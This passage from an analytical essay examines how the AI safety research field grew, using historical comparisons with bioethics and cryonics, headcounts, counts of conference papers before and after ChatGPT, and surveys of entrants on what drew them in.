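Europe offers a rough comparison. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, points out that European doctors faced the same disruptive inventions, but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. In America, the main medical association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903, which gave outsiders an opening. New technology was therefore not enough to create the field. But the comparison can't show how much the grants mattered, because American bioethicists had both the opening and the money.

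Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew much more slowly. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighboring fields, cryobiologists and chemists respectively.

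According to a cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Eric Drexler, who founded molecular nanotechnology, played little part in the US government's nanotechnology programme, which favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

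The advocates' claims may have been too implausible to attract scientists, and Muehlhauser accepts that this could be the whole explanation. But the quarrels probably hurt recruitment. Myers's work on targeted grants suggests that the scientists closest to a problem are by far the easiest to move to it, and the advocates had offended these scientists.

Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled research on AI risk as he saw it in mid-2016, when the field was tiny and philanthropists were trying to build it. This made the cases more useful to his employer, but it also favoured fields where philanthropists had been important. If AI safety later grew for other reasons, the comparison would have been misleading.

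He also needed good sources, and people write more histories of fields that succeed. Some of the material he searched was philanthropy's success stories. His cases therefore show that many successful fields had workshops and fellowships, but not how many fields failed despite having them. A fairer sample would include all the fields that foundations tried to build in, say, the 1960s, whether or not they succeeded.

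### Counting the people in AI safety

AI safety is no longer tiny. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a charity that advises people on their careers, only a few dozen people worked on it full-time in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. The more recent figures come from two counts by the same compiler, three years apart:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
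| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For the second count, the compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. The number of people at each is an informed guess.

The growth rates are uncertain too. The second search probably found some groups the first had missed, which would make growth look faster than it was. The compiler also fitted a curve to the technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year. That figure is probably too low, because the compiler counted every organisation at its present size throughout its history. The 2010 count, for example, includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which was founded that year.

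The count leaves out many academics who do safety research without calling it that, as well as most Chinese groups. It includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. For some groups it is too high. It lists 25 people at one Cambridge institute, though a member thought perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant.

About 120 of the technical researchers, or a fifth, work at organisations listed under interpretability. This share is rough because each organisation gets a single label. All 40 of Anthropic's people therefore count as interpretability researchers and none of Google DeepMind's do, although both companies have interpretability teams and other safety teams.

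There is no comparable headcount for 2026. That year, 2,000 or more research fellows are expected to finish their programmes, though some will attend more than one. That is nearly twice the 2025 workforce, so unless the 2025 count is far too low, most fellows can't be moving into new full-time jobs in the field.

80,000 Hours says that BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. BlueDot and the compiler must define "AI safety" very differently, because otherwise almost everyone in the field would be a BlueDot graduate. 80,000 Hours then assumes the courses made each of these people about 10% more likely to join the field, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That estimate depends on the 10% figure, for which the guide gives no evidence.

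The field could also have grown without becoming less neglected, if the rest of AI grew as quickly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that the number of safety articles rose 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023, but they still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO defines safety very broadly, so a narrower definition would give an even smaller share.

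### Before and after ChatGPT

80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in language models, but much of it to organised recruitment and training. It has a stake in this judgement, since its own work is field-building. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so if ChatGPT had been the main cause, growth should have begun after that date.

The table compares the number of technical safety organisations on the 2025 list that began each year with the number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences. A language model identified the safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all accepted papers.

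| Year | New organisations | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 9 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 14 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 15 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 5 (to September) | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | no count | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

The wave of new organisations began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Twenty-three started in 2021 and 2022, almost as many as in the following two years. An earlier outside event may have started the wave, since OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, in 2020. But organised recruitment was expanding at the same time, with MATS and BlueDot both starting in 2021, so the dates alone don't show what caused the growth.

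The timing of the papers fits ChatGPT's release better. Research and conference review each take months, so a jump in 2024 is roughly what one would expect if people changed direction in early 2023. The general boom in AI can't explain the jump, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall in 2026 as in 2019, but 111 times as many on safety. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

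However, ChatGPT could also have raised safety's share. Companies needed chatbots that followed instructions, and 457 of the 2,328 safety papers are about alignment training, which is partly a way to make a better product. The problem raised in *Safetywashing* applies here too, since some of these authors may have been working on general improvements.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to an organisation, programme or funder known for AI safety, either through an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The number of papers with such a link grew 30-fold, but most of the field's growth came from papers without one.

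This method misses about a tenth of affiliations, by its makers' estimate. It also misses influences that leave no record, such as a reading group an author attended as a student. But if field-builders recruited most of these authors, unrecorded influences would have to be much more common than recorded ones.

Researchers in other subjects took up language models without a comparable recruitment campaign. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) covers 59,293 papers on language models from 27 scientific fields and reports exponential growth since 2022. As with COVID-19, a dramatic enough event can draw in many researchers by itself.

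Cheap access to models probably helped. Before 2020 few people outside the large laboratories could experiment on a capable language model, but by 2023 a student could question one online for almost nothing or download a smaller one. The subjects of the papers fit this explanation. Adversarial robustness, the study of how small changes to an input can fool a system, was the largest subject until 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and accounts for 28% of safety papers over the whole period. Only 27 papers are about agent foundations, the theoretical work that MIRI pursued, which doesn't require a model. That may be partly because machine learning conferences favour experiments anyway.

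Outside events also created jobs. About 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count work at three government bodies, in Britain, the United States and the European Union, that opened in 2023 or 2024. Governments would probably not have created these bodies so quickly without ChatGPT. But the new bodies needed people who already understood the subject. Geoffrey Irving, for example, the British institute's chief scientist, came from safety research at Google DeepMind. Similarly, the American bioethicists already knew their subject when the commissions and courts sought experts.

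### Why the shares don't add up

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund, a large new source of money for AI safety, collapsed in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. If grants had been the main cause of the field's growth, that growth should have slowed in 2023. The number of new organisations did fall, from 14 to 10, before rising to 15, but numbers this small can change by chance. Safety papers doubled in 2023. Other funders remained, and much of that work had probably begun before the collapse, so the increase is weak evidence that the field could grow without FTX's money.

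Funding isn't clearly an outside cause or an organised one. Open Philanthropy chose to support AI safety, so its grants are part of the organised effort. But a commenter on the essay *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects a great deal of new money from people who became rich through Anthropic, and that wealth comes from the AI boom. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says funding is already surging, but there are too few grantmakers to spend it quickly.

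The larger difficulty is that outside events and recruitment multiply each other's effects. Before ChatGPT, many researchers had not taken the first of the six steps from bystander to contributor, which is hearing of the problem. Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers about AI safety, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. ChatGPT made that step much easier but did less for the later ones, which require a suitable question, feedback and a job. In a 2021 survey covered in the same analysis, academics especially wanted reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry wanted jobs and internships. An organiser of that survey recalled that many respondents had asked for help that already existed.

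With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this. Suppose that 1,000 able people a year hear of a problem and 2% of them enter the field, which makes 20 entrants. Then a famous event raises the audience to 5,000, while better courses raise the entry rate to 6%:

5,000 × 0.06 = 300 entrants

The field has gained 280 entrants a year. The event alone would have added 80, raising entry from 20 to 100 a year (5,000 × 0.02). The courses alone would have added 40, raising it from 20 to 60 (1,000 × 0.06). The other 160 needed both. An organiser could correctly say there would be 200 fewer entrants without the courses, and a sceptic could correctly say there would be 240 fewer without the event. These add up to 440 because the 160 are counted twice, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the growth came from each.

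A funder needs to know how many people more courses would add now that the event has happened, rather than that percentage. In the example, raising the entry rate by one percentage point would have brought in 10 more people before the event and 50 more after it. If AI safety works like this, recruitment became more valuable after ChatGPT, at least until the field ran out of mentors and jobs.

### What entrants say influenced them

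Asking people why they entered avoids some of the problems with dates. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect people in the distant future and includes reducing risks from AI, among other things. The survey was by invitation, and Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder mostly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good.

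Respondents first described what had most increased their likely effect on the world and picked their top four factors. Nearly half of these factors were clearly related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, or to neighbouring communities. Others were as general as a supportive family. Of the credit given to influences that Open Philanthropy could categorise, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and online forums.

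When respondents rated 34 named influences later in the survey, Open Philanthropy came first or second, but it came 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. They may have rated it highly because they were crediting it for the other projects it funded, or being polite to a funder who could see their names. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by leaving out of their final top three something they had earlier called one of the most important factors in their lives.

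The funder ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on its field-building grants, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Sixty percent named at least one project that her team funded among their top four influences:

| Influence | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
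| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 2% |

The 27 commonly named influences in Bergal's full table don't include prizes, open problem lists or shared benchmarks. MATS and the online course were still young in 2023, which may explain their low figures. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Writing did better than most training programmes, and this may be because people remember what first convinced them better than what later taught them the skills.

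The 60% is the share of entrants who had encountered a funded project, which doesn't show how many entered because of one. A quarter of respondents named a university group. If a quarter of similar students who never entered had also belonged to one, the groups would have made no difference. If only 2% had, the groups would look important, though some of the gap could arise because keen students are more likely to join. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mainly captured success stories and gives little information about people who started on this path and left.

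Data on university groups could provide a better test. In 2020, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40% to 55% of all the credit that went to groups, while those at Princeton and MIT received very little. All six universities have able students and were affected by ChatGPT, so a researcher could compare how many of each university's graduates went into AI safety before and after it had an active group. Because organisers probably start groups where students are already interested, the comparison would need data from several years before each group began.

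The surveys are particularly bad at measuring outside events. In 2020 Open Philanthropy told respondents not to list things that were also true of most people with similar abilities and backgrounds, because it wanted to know what had set them apart. ChatGPT reached nearly everyone in such a group, so someone who followed that instruction after 2022 could have changed career because of ChatGPT and still left it out.

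Credit is hard to divide even for one person. Marius Hobbhahn credited MATS with Apollo Research's existence, but according to the history Bergal published, someone gave Hobbhahn a book about superintelligence in 2015, during his first week at university. He then took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate, both to prepare for work on AI safety, and a grant paid for his first research on it in 2022, before MATS. The book, the grant and MATS may all have been necessary for Apollo.

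These answers all come from people whom a funder knew or thought promising. They describe the organised part of the field, which has a visible link to only 16% of safety papers in 2026. We still mostly have to guess why the other authors took up the subject. A researcher could choose 300 of the 2026 papers at random and ask each first author when they started working on safety, what they worked on before, and whether they would have changed subject if ChatGPT had never appeared.
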